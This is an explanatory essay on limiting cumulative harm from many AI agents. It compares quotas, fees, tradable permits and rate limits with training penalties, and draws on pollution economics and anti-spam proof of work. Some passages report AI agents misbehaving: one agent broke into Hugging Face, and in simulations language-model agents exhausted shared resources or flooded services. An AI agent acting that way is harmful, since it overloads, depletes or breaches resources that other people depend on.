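# Limiting cumulative harm from AI agents: quotas, prices and rate limits compared with training penalties

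## How small harms from many AI agents add up

Cumulative harm from AI agents is the total harm from many automated actions, each too small for anyone to bother stopping. One unwanted message wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time, but a hundred thousand can make a forum or a review process unusable. This can happen even when the messages come from programs that belong to different people and run on different models, and no single sender has done anything that would ordinarily count as serious.

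There are two broad ways to limit the total harm. Whoever controls the resource that the agents share can cap, slow or charge for their actions. The developer of a model can also penalize harm during training, so that agents built on the model learn to do less of it. The first approach comes from the economics of pollution and congestion and the second from machine learning, so comparing them requires some vocabulary from both fields.

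### Agents, operators and rewards

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" for an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with several uncertain steps and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. The agents discussed here consist of a large language model and the software around it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, describe how the two work in a loop. The model plans a step, the software turns the model's output into an action, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. An agent can take a hundred actions this way without a person starting each one.

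The operator is the person or company that runs an agent and pays for it. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the operator chooses the agent's objectives and tools and holds the account with the firm that hosts the model. The operator is usually not that firm, and many operators can run agents on one developer's model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, operators can also modify the model itself.

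Operators can cause harm without intending to. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. They also mention agents that spam people because the operator set too broad a goal or a faulty stopping condition.

Developers shape the behaviour of such agents partly by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, explains the method. At each step the learner receives a reward, which is a single number, and training favours the behaviour that brings the largest total. The people who set up the task decide what earns reward. For example, a robot that collects empty soda cans might get +1 for each can and a negative reward when it bumps into things.

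An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as one game of chess or one assignment for an AI agent. In the simplest case, the agent is trained to maximise the sum of its rewards over the episode, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the last step. The next episode starts afresh, however the last one ended. If an action is harmful only because the same agent, or ten thousand copies of it, did the same thing in other episodes, the sum for any one episode is the same as if the action were harmless, unless the developer adds a term for that harm.

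### A review queue with 200 agents

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who neither chose it nor are paid for it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the analysis to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used industrial smoke as an illustration in 1920. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the soot that falls on the neighbours, so the price of the factory's goods covers only part of what they cost society, and the factory makes too many of them.

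Agents produce externalities when they act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a purchasing agent's order changes a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash, though neither took part in the decision to use an agent for purchasing. The same work says an agent's error differs from a clerk's in how far it spreads before anyone checks, which in its example is forty orders.

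The numbers in this small example are fictional. A group of volunteers reads everything submitted to a public review queue. There are 200 agents, each with its own operator, and each can send one submission a day. The value of a submission to its operator ranges evenly from almost $10 for the keenest operator down to nothing for the least keen. Q is the number of submissions on a given day. If the operators are ranked from keenest to least keen, the Qth submission is worth 10 − 0.05Q dollars to its operator. Economists call this the marginal benefit, and for the 100th submission it is $5.

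The damage falls on the volunteers and everyone else waiting for a review, and comes to 0.075Q² dollars a day. Marginal damage, the extra harm from adding one submission to those already there, is therefore 0.15Q dollars, or within a few cents of that when counting whole submissions.

| Submissions in the day | Total value to operators | Total damage | Damage added by the last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
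| 1 | $9.95 | $0.075 | $0.075 |
| 20 | about $190 | $30 | $2.93 |
| 100 | about $750 | $750 | $14.93 |
| 200 | about $1,000 | $3,000 | $29.93 |

A lone submission does 7.5 cents of harm and brings its operator almost $10, so nobody would want to prevent it. At 100 submissions a day, the harm equals the benefit. At 200, the operators gain a total of $1,000 and everyone else loses $3,000.

The damage grows so fast because submissions interfere with each other. The formula 0.075Q² equals 7.5 cents for each submission plus 15 cents for each pair of submissions that share the queue on the same day. With 200 submissions there are 19,900 pairs, which account for $2,985 of the $3,000 in damage. The individual submissions account for the other $15. Testing each of the 200 agents alone in an empty queue and adding up the results would therefore give only $15, which is too low by a factor of 200.

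The last agent to arrive is no more to blame than any other. Removing any one of the 200 submissions, including the first, reduces the damage by about $30. Each operator pays nothing to send a submission, earns up to $10 from it, and adds about $30 in damage that other people pay for.

The result hardly changes if the operators suffer the damage themselves. Suppose the 200 operators bear the $3,000 of damage equally. Each then bears one two-hundredth of the harm its own submission causes, about 15 cents, and still sends the submission if it is worth more than that. That leaves 197 submissions a day. Reid and colleagues describe a real-world counterpart in which a team of agents shares a pool of credits for an online service. Each agent has an incentive to draw on the pool whenever that helps its own task. The credits run out well before the next day's refill, and work stops for all the agents,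 including those that used very few.

Harm of this type may go unnoticed. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give three reasons why it gets less attention than a single disaster. There is no striking event. Other causes are at work at the same time, so it is hard to say what the AI contributed. And measuring a gradual change requires choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline, which is more work than scoring one answer as acceptable or not. Their subject is long-term use of chatbots, and they offer the comparison with social media as a guide to what researchers should look for, without claiming that the harm has occurred. They warn against inferring that a system is safe because no output in the sample was unacceptable. That inference also fails for the review queue, because an inspector could read all 200 submissions and find nothing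 wrong with any of them.

Harm is harder to trace to its source with agents than with chatbots, because different parties hold the evidence. As Chocron and colleagues explain, the service that suffers the harm has a record of the traffic but cannot tell which account is behind it, while the firm that hosts the model knows the account but cannot see what the agent did elsewhere. When an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its side while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. That incident was high-profile and both companies had ample staff to investigate it, but nobody will do the same for a harm of 7.5 cents.

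### Harm that passes and harm that accumulates

Harm to the review queue does not carry over from one day to the next. The volunteers clear or discard each day's submissions, so the next morning's queue is empty. At 200 submissions a day, the damage is $3,000 a day, or $90,000 over a 30-day month. If the agents stop, the harm stops.

Other harm persists after the action that caused it. If each of the 200 agents adds one false entry a day to a public database and nobody removes any, there will be 6,000 after thirty days and 73,000 after a year, and each can mislead readers every day it remains. If maintainers instead find and delete a tenth of the false entries each day, the number climbs towards 2,000, where deletions match the 200 added daily. An entry then lasts ten days on average, so it does about ten times as much harm in total as on its first day. If every agent stopped at that point,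 2,000 false entries would remain, and deleting half of them would take about a week. The harm on any given day depends on how many false entries have built up, but a daily limit controls only how fast new ones are added.

Some resources repair themselves up to a point. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language-model agents produce and use electricity and draw on a common reserve. The reserve refills under moderate use and degrades when the agents take out more than comes back. Each agent's goal is to keep its own supply going, and none is instructed to protect the reserve. Reid and colleagues cite an earlier set of simulations, GovSim, in which language models managed a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. With neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. These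 stylised games show what models do when nobody mentions conservation, which may be a common situation in practice but is not the only one.

Damage can also jump at a threshold, rather than growing smoothly with each submission as it does in the queue example. Suppose the volunteers can read 100 submissions a day without strain, but at the 101st they give up and close the queue, at a cost of $3,000. The first 100 submissions then do no damage, the 101st does $3,000 worth, and the remaining 99 add nothing. Even careful measurements on a day with fewer than 100 submissions would show zero harm.

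Shared resources such as power lines and pools of credits often serve everyone until total demand exceeds capacity. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied populations of agents that repeatedly decide whether to try for a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. When the resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting each agent learn individually made overload worse. When it was plentiful, the same two factors brought overload close to zero. So whether an agent is harmful can depend on a capacity that neither its operator nor its developer can observe.

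Harm that accumulates can also have a threshold. Reid and colleagues give the example of a reservoir, where each day's withdrawals add to those of earlier days and the loss becomes severe once the total exceeds what the reservoir can sustain.

### Who can act, and what they have to measure

An environment-side limit is a quota, price or rate limit enforced outside the agent, whatever model the agent runs on. A quota is a fixed maximum number of actions, either for one identity or for everyone together, and a rate limit is a quota per unit of time that software enforces automatically. A Pigouvian charge is a fee per action equal to the damage done by one more action when total activity is at its best level. For the review queue, that level is 50 submissions a day, which a daily cap of 50 or a fee of $7.50 per submission would in principle achieve. The resource owner, the service provider or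 the state can impose such a limit. Reid and colleagues assign the job to whoever runs the common infrastructure. They dismiss voluntary restraint, arguing that an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to others whose agents do not. Faivre and Cen note that a state using taxation can make the developer, the operator or the cloud provider liable for the tax, and can have a different party collect it.

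A quota requires the enforcer to count actions and know who is behind them, since one operator can register under many names. A charge also requires an estimate of marginal damage. Faivre and Cen concede that such estimates are often hard to obtain, and that a poorly chosen proxy for the harm makes the tax either too low to matter or so high that it suppresses useful activity. The enforcer does not need to know anything about the model, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an actor can be made to bear a harm only if someone can trace the harm to that actor. A fee charged on entry to the queue avoids part of this problem because it is collected before any harm occurs.

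A training-side penalty is a deduction for harm in the reward from which an agent learns. The penalty weight, usually written λ, sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of measured harm. The developer, or anyone else who trains the model further, can apply the penalty, and the model keeps the resulting behaviour wherever it is used, including places with no gate and nobody to collect a fee. The developer must be able to score the harm of an episode during training, when submissions go to a simulated queue and no volunteer is there to complain. The score must also account for the other submissions in the queue, because the same submission does 7.5 cents of damage in an empty queue and about $30 behind 199 others. A developer who scores each episode alone will therefore deduct far too little. To get the deduction right, the developer needs to forecast how many agents will be using the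 queue once the model is in service, including agents that run on competitors' models.

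## Choosing between a price and a cap

Another submission to the review queue is worth having as long as its value to the operator exceeds the damage it adds. At Q submissions a day, one more is worth 10 − 0.05Q dollars and adds 0.15Q dollars of damage. The two are equal at Q = 50, where each is $7.50. The first 50 submissions are worth $437.50 to their operators and do $187.50 of damage, for a net value of $250 a day. At 200 submissions, the net value is −$2,000 a day.

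### A fee of $7.50

If a submission costs $7.50, the 50 operators who value theirs most will pay and the other 150 will stay away. The queue's owner does not have to find out who the 50 are.

The fee brings in $375 a day, twice the damage, because operators pay for each submission as if it did as much damage as the last one. The 50 operators who pay it are left with a total of $62.50 in value. When the queue was free, the 200 operators gained $1,000, so they have good reason to oppose the fee even though the total gain, counting everyone, is larger with it. The owner could reduce their opposition by returning the money, provided an operator's refund does not grow with the number of submissions it sends.

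An owner can easily set the fee at the wrong level. With 200 submissions in the queue, one more does about $30 of damage, but a $30 fee would empty the queue, since no submission is worth more than $10. An owner who reset the fee each morning to match the previous day's marginal damage would charge $30 one day and nothing the next, and the queue would alternate between empty and full. To find the Pigouvian charge, the owner needs to know what submissions are worth as well as what harm they do.

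### A cap of 50, with permits

A cap of 50 submissions a day gives the same net benefit of $250, but only if the places go to the submissions worth most. If the owner allots the places by lottery, the 50 submissions are worth $5 each on average, or $250 in total, and subtracting $187.50 of damage leaves only $62.50. Lowering the cap to 33 raises this to about $83, the most a lottery can achieve. A quota of one submission every four days for each agent has the same fault, because an operator with a $9 submission waits as long as an operator with a $1 submission.

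Tradable permits solve this problem. The owner issues 50 permits a day, each good for one submission, and lets operators buy and sell them. An operator who draws a permit but has only a $3 use for it gains more by selling it to someone with a $9 use. Trading stops when the 50 operators who value the permits most hold them. The price settles at $7.50, since at any lower price more than 50 operators would want one. If the owner auctions the permits, the owner collects the $375, as with a fee. If the owner gives them away, that money goes to whoever receives them, and a lottery with one ticket per account would reward operators for opening more accounts.

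According to Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, the economist John Dales proposed tradable pollution permits in 1968, and David Montgomery proved in 1972 that they are equivalent to a tax if everything is known with certainty. For every tax there is a number of permits whose market price equals the tax, and for every number of permits there is a tax with the same effect.

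### When the value of a submission is uncertain

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman showed that a price and a cap are no longer equivalent when the regulator is unsure about costs and benefits. A fee fixes the price of a submission and lets the number of submissions vary, while a cap fixes the number and lets the permit price vary.

Suppose that half of all days are busy, perhaps because of a deadline, and every submission on those days is worth $2 more than usual. On quiet days, every submission is worth $2 less than usual. The operators know which kind of day it is, but the owner has to set the fee or the cap beforehand.

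| | Busy day | Quiet day | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible total | 60 submissions, $360 | 40 submissions, $160 | $260 |
| Cap of 50 | 50 submissions, $350 | 50 submissions, $150 | $250 |
| Fee of $7.50 | 90 submissions, $270 | 10 submissions, $70 | $170 |

The cap allows ten too few submissions on busy days and ten too many on quiet ones. The fee allows thirty too many on busy days and thirty too few on quiet ones, and does worse than the cap by $80 a day.

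The general formula takes only a few lines. Let the Qth submission be worth 10 + θ − bQ, where θ is the day's shock, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Marginal damage is dQ. The owner picks the cap and the fee that are best for an average day, 50 submissions and $7.50. Under the cap the number stays at 50. Under the fee, operators keep sending until 10 + θ − bQ = 7.50, so the number differs from 50 by x = θ/b. Those x submissions are worth (7.50 + θ)x − bx²/2 to their operators and do 7.50x + dx²/2 of damage. The terms in 7.50 cancel, and the advantage of the fee over the cap on that day is

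θx − (b + d)x²/2 = θ²(b − d)/(2b²).

Averaged over many days, this becomes σ²(b − d)/(2b²). With σ = 2, b = 0.05 and d = 0.15, it comes to −$80, as in the table.

Weitzman's 2018 paper has the same formula in different letters. It is about firms that cut pollution, so its c, the slope of the marginal cost of cutting, corresponds to b here, which measures what operators give up by not sending. Its b, the slope of the marginal benefit of cutting, corresponds to the queue's d. The paper adds the formula up over two periods to get (E[θ₁²] + E[θ₂²])/(2c²) × (c − b), where E denotes the average over possible shocks.

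Now suppose submissions barely interfere with each other, so that d is 0.01. The best total for an average day is then 167 and the fee is $1.67. On busy days the fee leads to 207 submissions (so a few newcomers have to join the 200 agents), while the best total is 200. On quiet days it leads to 127, while the best total is 133. The fee misses the best total by about 7 and the cap misses it by 33, so the fee does better by $32 a day.

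Uncertainty about the damage affects the comparison only if it is correlated with uncertainty about the value. Otherwise it worsens the results of both instruments equally. Suppose d is 0.01 and each submission does an extra $2 of damage on busy days, when the volunteers are hurrying to meet the same deadline. The owner adjusts both the fee and the cap for the higher average damage. The cap now does better than the fee by $8, because the fee admits the most submissions on the days when they do the most harm.

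### Steep damage and thresholds

A cap is better than a price when marginal damage rises faster than marginal benefit falls (d > b). Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, explain this with two extreme cases. If every unit does the same harm, a tax equal to that harm is right however many units there turn out to be. If marginal damage rises very steeply, there is in effect a threshold that must not be crossed, and a limit on quantity is the efficient way to stay below it.

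The threshold matters a lot in the queue that closes at the 101st submission, at a cost of $3,000. With the same busy and quiet days, a cap of 100 prevents the closure and yields an average of $750 a day. A $5 fee brings in an average of 100 submissions a day but 140 on busy days, so the queue closes every other day and the owner loses an average of $710 a day. A $7 fee keeps busy days to 100 submissions but brings in only 20 on quiet days, and the average is $550 a day, the most any single fee can yield.

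An owner who knows neither slope can still use the size of the cut that seems right as a guide to choosing between a cap and a fee. In the simple model, uncontrolled agents send 10/b submissions and the best total is 10/(b + d), which is less than half as many exactly when d is greater than b. A cap is therefore better if the owner wants to remove more than half the traffic, and a fee is better for a smaller cut. This rule only works if the first submission of the day does almost no damage. If each submission did $8 of harm regardless of how many others there were, the best total would be 40, a cut of 80%, but a flat $8 fee would beat the cap by $40 a day.

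A $2 change in value moves the number of submissions by 2/b, so a fee can miss the intended number by more when the slope b of the benefit line is small. Copying an agent costs little, and if an operator's thousandth submission is worth nearly as much as its first, a fee that is slightly too low could allow far more submissions than intended.

Weitzman's formula requires probabilities, and an owner facing a new kind of agent may have none. In *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, a working paper on carbon policy, Hill (2024) drops this requirement and judges each policy by its highest expected cost under any probability distribution the evidence allows. When the evidence yields only upper and lower bounds, the best cap never does worse than the best tax. If the slope of marginal costs is known only to be positive, the cap does strictly better.

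Hill's argument starts from the highest cost curve that the evidence allows. Under that curve the best tax and the best cap lead to the same quantity, so the tax cannot have a better worst case. But the evidence also allows curves that flatten out, and under those the tax reduces the quantity too much. In the queue, the owner might find that many operators expected to pay $7.50 value their submissions at only $7.40, and the fee would then drive away dozens of submissions that the queue had room for. Hill's ranking depends on judging policies by their worst case, which ignores the situations where a fee does better. When reliable probabilities account for most of the uncertainty, his more general result comes close to Weitzman's, and a tax can again be the better choice.

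### Unused quota and mixed schemes

Operators may ask to carry unused permits over to another day, but in the queue this costs money. Weitzman compares fixed caps and fixed prices with permits that firms can save for a later period or borrow from it. In his model, these flexible permits always rank between the other two, even when firms know their future costs perfectly. If a quiet day follows a busy one, operators with 100 permits for the two days use 90 on the first and 10 on the second, as they would under the fee. If the two days are alike, they use 50 on each. When busy and quiet days come at random, flexible permits produce an average of $210 a day, halfway between the fee's $170 and the cap's $250.

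Combining a fee with a cap works better. Suppose the owner issues 50 permits, sells extra ones at $9 and buys unused ones back at $6. On a busy day the price of a permit would otherwise rise to $9.50, so operators buy ten more from the owner and send 60 submissions. On a quiet day it would otherwise fall to $5.50, so they sell ten back and send 40. These are the best possible totals, and the average net value is $260. With more than two kinds of day, the scheme would come close to the best result but not reach it.

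Weitzman traces the idea of combining a fee with a cap to a 1976 paper by Roberts and Spence. A well-chosen combination cannot do worse than a fee or a cap alone, because both are special cases of the combined scheme. It is a fee if the owner buys and sells at the same price, and a cap if the owner never buys or sells. Newell and Pizer agreed that hybrids are superior but noted that governments rarely, if ever, used them.

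A computer that controls access to a queue can respond within the day, so the queue's owner could collect bids each morning. The owner would accept them from the highest down, stopping when the next bid is lower than the damage that submission would add. This gives 60 submissions on busy days and 40 on quiet ones without a forecast of demand. The owner still has to know how much damage each additional submission would add, and the operators have to be willing to wait until bidding closes.

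### Harm that accumulates

Economists call harm that builds up, like that of the false database entries, a stock externality. The standard example is carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Whether a false entry arrives on Monday or Tuesday makes little difference, so there is little reason to stop operators from carrying permits over. In Weitzman's model, when harm depends on the total over both periods, flexible permits do better than fixed ones whatever the slopes of the marginal cost and benefit curves.

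Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, model the next period's stock as a fixed fraction of the current stock, the part that survives, plus whatever is added in the current period. They report that earlier models of this kind agreed that steeper marginal damage favours quotas, as in Weitzman's original result, and that slower decay and greater concern for the future do too. Under a quota the regulator knows the next period's stock, but under a tax the regulator controls only its average, and any error persists in the stock.

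An error in setting a fee does more harm when false entries persist. Suppose that the harm from false entries rises with the square of their number and that a fee lets in ten too many on Monday. If maintainers remove a tenth of the entries each day, nine of the ten are left on Tuesday and about eight on Wednesday. The expected harm from an error grows with its square, so over time it adds up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3 times the harm on the first day. If maintainers remove only one entry in a hundred each day, the total is about 50 times the harm on the first day. These figures assume that the owner never tightens the limit to make up for the error and gives later days the same weight as Monday. In effect, d is 5 or 50 times as large as it would be if the entries vanished overnight.

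Despite this apparently strong case for quotas, Newell and Pizer found that for climate change a price gained almost five times as much as a quantity limit. A single year's emissions are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, so the first tonne of the year does almost the same harm as the last. Marginal damage rises so little within the year that even a large multiple of its slope is small. The same can happen in the database. After a year without deletions, another day's 200 false entries raise the total by only 0.3%. The harm from the next entry hardly depends on how many arrive that day, so the same fee works on busy and quiet days.

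Newell and Pizer also found a counterpart to the rule about removing half the traffic. Damage steep enough to justify a quantity limit also justifies deep cuts, so anyone who favours modest cuts should favour a price. They put the dividing line at a reduction of about 40%. They therefore criticised the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that relied on quantity limits to cut global emissions by only about 5%. The rule does not hold if the stock is less than about twenty times the yearly flow, or if benefits and costs diverge by more than 10% a year. It would be a poor guide for a database that levels off at 2,000 false entries, because that is only ten days' worth of additions.

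Hoel and Karp tested whether taxes still do better than quotas when the regulator does not know the slope of firms' marginal cost lines. Earlier models had treated only the height of the line as uncertain. Taxes still did better for greenhouse gases across the range of published damage estimates. In their simulations, however, a larger existing stock of pollution favoured quotas, because it raises marginal damage and a quota makes the reduction certain. For long-lived pollutants, taxes also led to a larger stock in the long run.

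An owner who charges a fee for accumulating harm should therefore watch for permanent shifts in demand. Busy and quiet days roughly cancel out in the total, but if agents become cheaper to run and stay cheaper, an unchanged fee admits too many every day, and the excess adds up. Where harm jumps at some level of the stock, as with the overdrawn reservoir, each added unit no longer does about the same damage near that level, and the owner has reason to switch from a fee to a cap before the stock reaches it.

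### Taxing AI for the harm it does

Economists who have studied AI disagree about whether corrective taxes would work. The most pessimistic are Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a single developer chooses how far a new algorithm departs from existing ones. Bigger departures are more useful, but their side effects are harder to predict. The government can tax harm after it occurs or tax expected harm in advance. If everyone agrees on the odds of harm and the developer can pay for any harm that results, either tax leads the developer to the best choice for society.

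Taxing actual harm fails when the developer cannot pay, and the same problem would arise with agents. Suppose one submission in 10,000 carries an attack that costs the queue $50,000. The expected harm is $5 per submission, but an operator with only $1,000 to lose faces an expected penalty of ten cents. An entry fee avoids this problem because it is charged in advance.

Charging in advance works less well when the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk. A developer who thinks the harm unlikely will release products that the regulator considers too risky, even while paying a tax based on the regulator's estimate. The developer in the model also suffers some of the harm, so a pessimistic one is cautious even without a tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore add a correction to the tax equal to the gap between the regulator's expectation and the developer's. To calculate it, the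 regulator has to know what the developer believes, and a developer who pretends to be pessimistic pays less. Even if the developer reports its beliefs honestly, the tax corrects only the decision to release, not the earlier decision about how risky an algorithm to build, because the two sides also disagree about what they will learn from testing.

They conclude that such taxes are "unworkable in an AI context" and propose compulsory trials followed by official approval. This approach is also second best, because developers may still build riskier algorithms than society would want.

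Their argument is stronger for new models with unknown effects than for a review queue. The volunteers see the harm from submissions every day, and the owner can correct a bad estimate within a week. An operator's opinion about the damage also matters little, because the operator bears almost none of it and decides by comparing the fee with the value of a submission. Disagreement about the harm becomes a serious obstacle when the harm is rare or takes months to appear.

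Faivre and Cen are more favourable to taxing AI, though they regard taxes as one tool among several. They want a corrective tax to fall on something the taxpayer can still reduce and officials can verify. If it falls on a proxy for the harm, such as a data centre's water use, a single rate will be wrong in many places, because a gallon matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Firms may also move the taxed activity abroad or reorganise to stay just below a threshold. The tax can still work if firms pass it on to customers, because higher prices reduce demand.

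Faivre and Cen also think that some harms should not have a price. Charging for privacy violations or discrimination would imply that some amount is acceptable if somebody pays. A similar objection could apply to charging agents for fraudulent submissions. The $7.50 fee is meant for legitimate submissions that cause congestion, and paying it should not entitle anyone to send forged documents.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable annual permits for the computing power that companies use to run AI models. A governing body would give out the permits for free so that companies don't relocate, and companies could save them for later years. Each company's allocation would be its output multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. The permits are meant to reduce emissions and help smaller firms compete, not to limit harm by agents.

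Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less computing power under their scheme. But in the proof, the price of an allowance is fixed, and a company's computing depends on that price, not on how many allowances it receives. A tax at the same rate would have the same effect, so the proof does not show what the cap adds. The allocation rule also weakens the cap. Companies receive more allowances for more output, which in this scheme means more computing, so the total number of allowances can grow with the industry unless the benchmark tightens fast enough.

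An older method, grandfathering, bases each company's allowances on its past emissions. Applied to the volunteers' review queue, it would give the most permits to whoever had flooded the queue the most, and operators who heard about the plan in advance would have a reason to flood it first. Auctioning the permits would avoid this. Allowances for computing power would be a poor substitute for permits to submit, because a useful submission and a worthless one can take the same computing power to write, and both take up the volunteers' time.

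## Postage and proof of work against email spam

Email has the same flaw as the free review queue. Sending a message costs almost nothing, and the recipients and their mail providers bear the burden of handling it. Since 1992 researchers have proposed making senders spend computer time or money, and critics have tested those proposals against real prices and mail traffic.

### What spam costs and what it earns

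Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. The total covers the time people lose to spam that reaches them and the money firms spend on servers and filters. It is lower than the $50 billion others often cite, but would be much higher if firms had not already invested in filtering.

Rao and Reiley compare this cost with the roughly $200 million a year that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in worldwide. The estimate draws on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations. In 2008, one team took over part of Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller), and pointed the links in its messages to a harmless imitation of an online pharmacy. The team then counted the visitors who tried to buy something. About 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases,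 worth some $2,700.

Dividing the cost of spam in the United States by spammers' worldwide revenue of $200 million gives a ratio of about 100 to 1. The ratio would be higher if both figures covered the same area. By the same measure, driving a car costs other people a fraction of what it is worth to the driver, and car theft costs them very roughly 7 to 30 times what the thief gains. The review queue at 200 submissions a day, with $3,000 of damage and $1,000 of value, has a ratio of 3.

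Spam can be worth sending even when it earns very little, because sending it is so cheap. Rao and Reiley compare spam with other ways of advertising. A campaign breaks even when the profit from its sales covers the cost of its messages, so the number of sales it needs is proportional to the cost of each message.

| Way of advertising | Cost of reaching 1,000 people | Sales needed per 100,000 people, at $50 profit each |
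|---|---|---|
| Postal mail | $250–$1,000 | 500–2,000 |
| Super Bowl television advert | $20 | 40 |
| Online display advert | $1–$5 | 2–10 |
| Spam, bought from a spammer | $0.10–$0.50 | 0.2–1 |
| Spam, sent through a botnet | $0.03 | 0.06 |

To break even, a firm that advertises by post needs at least one buyer per 200 letters, while a spammer with a botnet needs one per 1.7 million emails or so. The Storm campaign got only one per 12.5 million, partly because filters stopped most of its messages. It made sense only for someone who already controlled the botnet and paid nothing extra to send more.

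With a ratio of 100 to 1, the best amount of spam is close to none. Any fee above what a spammer earns per message, a tiny fraction of a cent, would make spam unprofitable, but it would also fall on ordinary mail. One price suited every submission to the review queue because each did the same damage. Most emails do no damage, and a mail server that charges before anyone has read the message charges friends and spammers the same amount.

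### Paying with computer time

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle based on the message before the recipient's computer would accept the email. Someone who sends a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice, but someone who sends millions would run out of computer time. Their scheme relied on a central authority that held a secret key.

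In 1997 Adam Back independently invented hashcash, which needs no authority. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. Nobody can predict the string without doing the calculation. MIT Technology Review's *A Better Way To Squelch Spam?*, an article by developers of the hashcash-based mail filter Camram, explains the procedure.

1. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a random number into one piece of text.
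2. It calculates the hash of that text.
3. If the hash begins with a required number of zeros, the text is a valid stamp. If not, the computer adds one to the number and tries again.
4. The recipient's computer calculates the hash once, checks the zeros, the address and the date, and rejects any stamp it has seen before.

Each try has one chance in 2ⁿ of producing n zeros, so the sender needs 2ⁿ tries on average. Camram required 23 zeros, or about 8.4 million tries, which took about 15 seconds on a computer of the time. Each additional zero doubles the sender's work, but the recipient still calculates only one hash. Because the address is part of the stamp, a spammer can't use one stamp for a million recipients.

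The method also works outside email. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes "client puzzles", which a server sends to anyone who asks for a connection. The server sets aside memory and processing power only after it receives a correct solution.

Unlike the $7.50 fee on the review queue, a payment in computer time goes to nobody. If the 50 operators each burned $7.50 worth of computing, they would keep $62.50 of value in total while the volunteers still suffered $187.50 of damage, a net loss of $125 a day. In that example the damage is three times the value the operators keep at any price, so no charge in burned computing would make the queue worth keeping open.

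Proof of work for email escapes this problem only if honest senders use computers that would otherwise sit idle. Solving the puzzles then costs them very little, and the puzzles act mainly as a rate limit on each machine. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a machine that must spend 10 seconds on each email can send at most 8,640 a day.

Machines differ greatly in speed, however, so a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a fast desktop in 2004 could take an hour or more on a handheld. Dwork and others later designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less than processor speed, and reduced the gap between the fastest and slowest machines to about a factor of four.

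### How hard the puzzle has to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long a puzzle would have to take to stop spam, starting with spammers who buy their own machines. A $500 computer that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day. Electricity adds 25 cents and the internet connection at most another 25, for a total of up to $1 a day. Spammers at the time charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, so a machine had to send 20,000 emails a day to cover that cost. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a puzzle that takes 4.3 seconds per email would limit the machine to about 20,000 emails and leave the spammer no profit.

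But the price of spam would probably rise if there were less of it. Spammers once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton argue that advertisers could afford that again. About 0.003% of recipients bought something, so each sale would cost $33 in advertising. A mortgage lead was worth $50, a mobile phone sale about $85, and some sellers of fake medicine charged $59.95 for something that cost $2.50 to make. Laurie and Clayton also allow the spammer a wage of $100 a day from 100 machines. With running costs, each machine then has to earn $2 a day, which takes 2,000 emails at the higher price. A puzzle that takes 43 seconds would limit each machine to that number. A spammer who only wanted to cover running costs would need just 1,000 emails a day from each machine, so the puzzle would have to take 86 seconds.

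The second half of their argument considers spammers who use other people's infected computers instead of paying for their own. Viruses had already infected a million or more computers at a time. An infected computer that sends spam attracts complaints, but one that only solves puzzles for a spammer elsewhere would be nearly impossible to detect. In June 2004, people received about 47 billion spam emails and 25 billion legitimate ones a day. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each of a million hijacked machines to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

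| Laurie and Clayton's spammer | Emails per machine per day | Length of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Buys machines, charges 0.005 cents | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds |
| Buys machines, charges 0.1 cents, earns a wage | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| Hijacks a million machines, spam at 1% of legitimate mail | 250 | 346 seconds |
| Hijacks a million machines, spam at 0.1% of legitimate mail | 25 | about 58 minutes |

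The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton exempt from the puzzle. The limit of 250 is only four times that average. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average, but a spammer would buy fast machines while honest senders would use whatever they had. That difference in speed, a factor of four, cuts the margin to about eight times the average.

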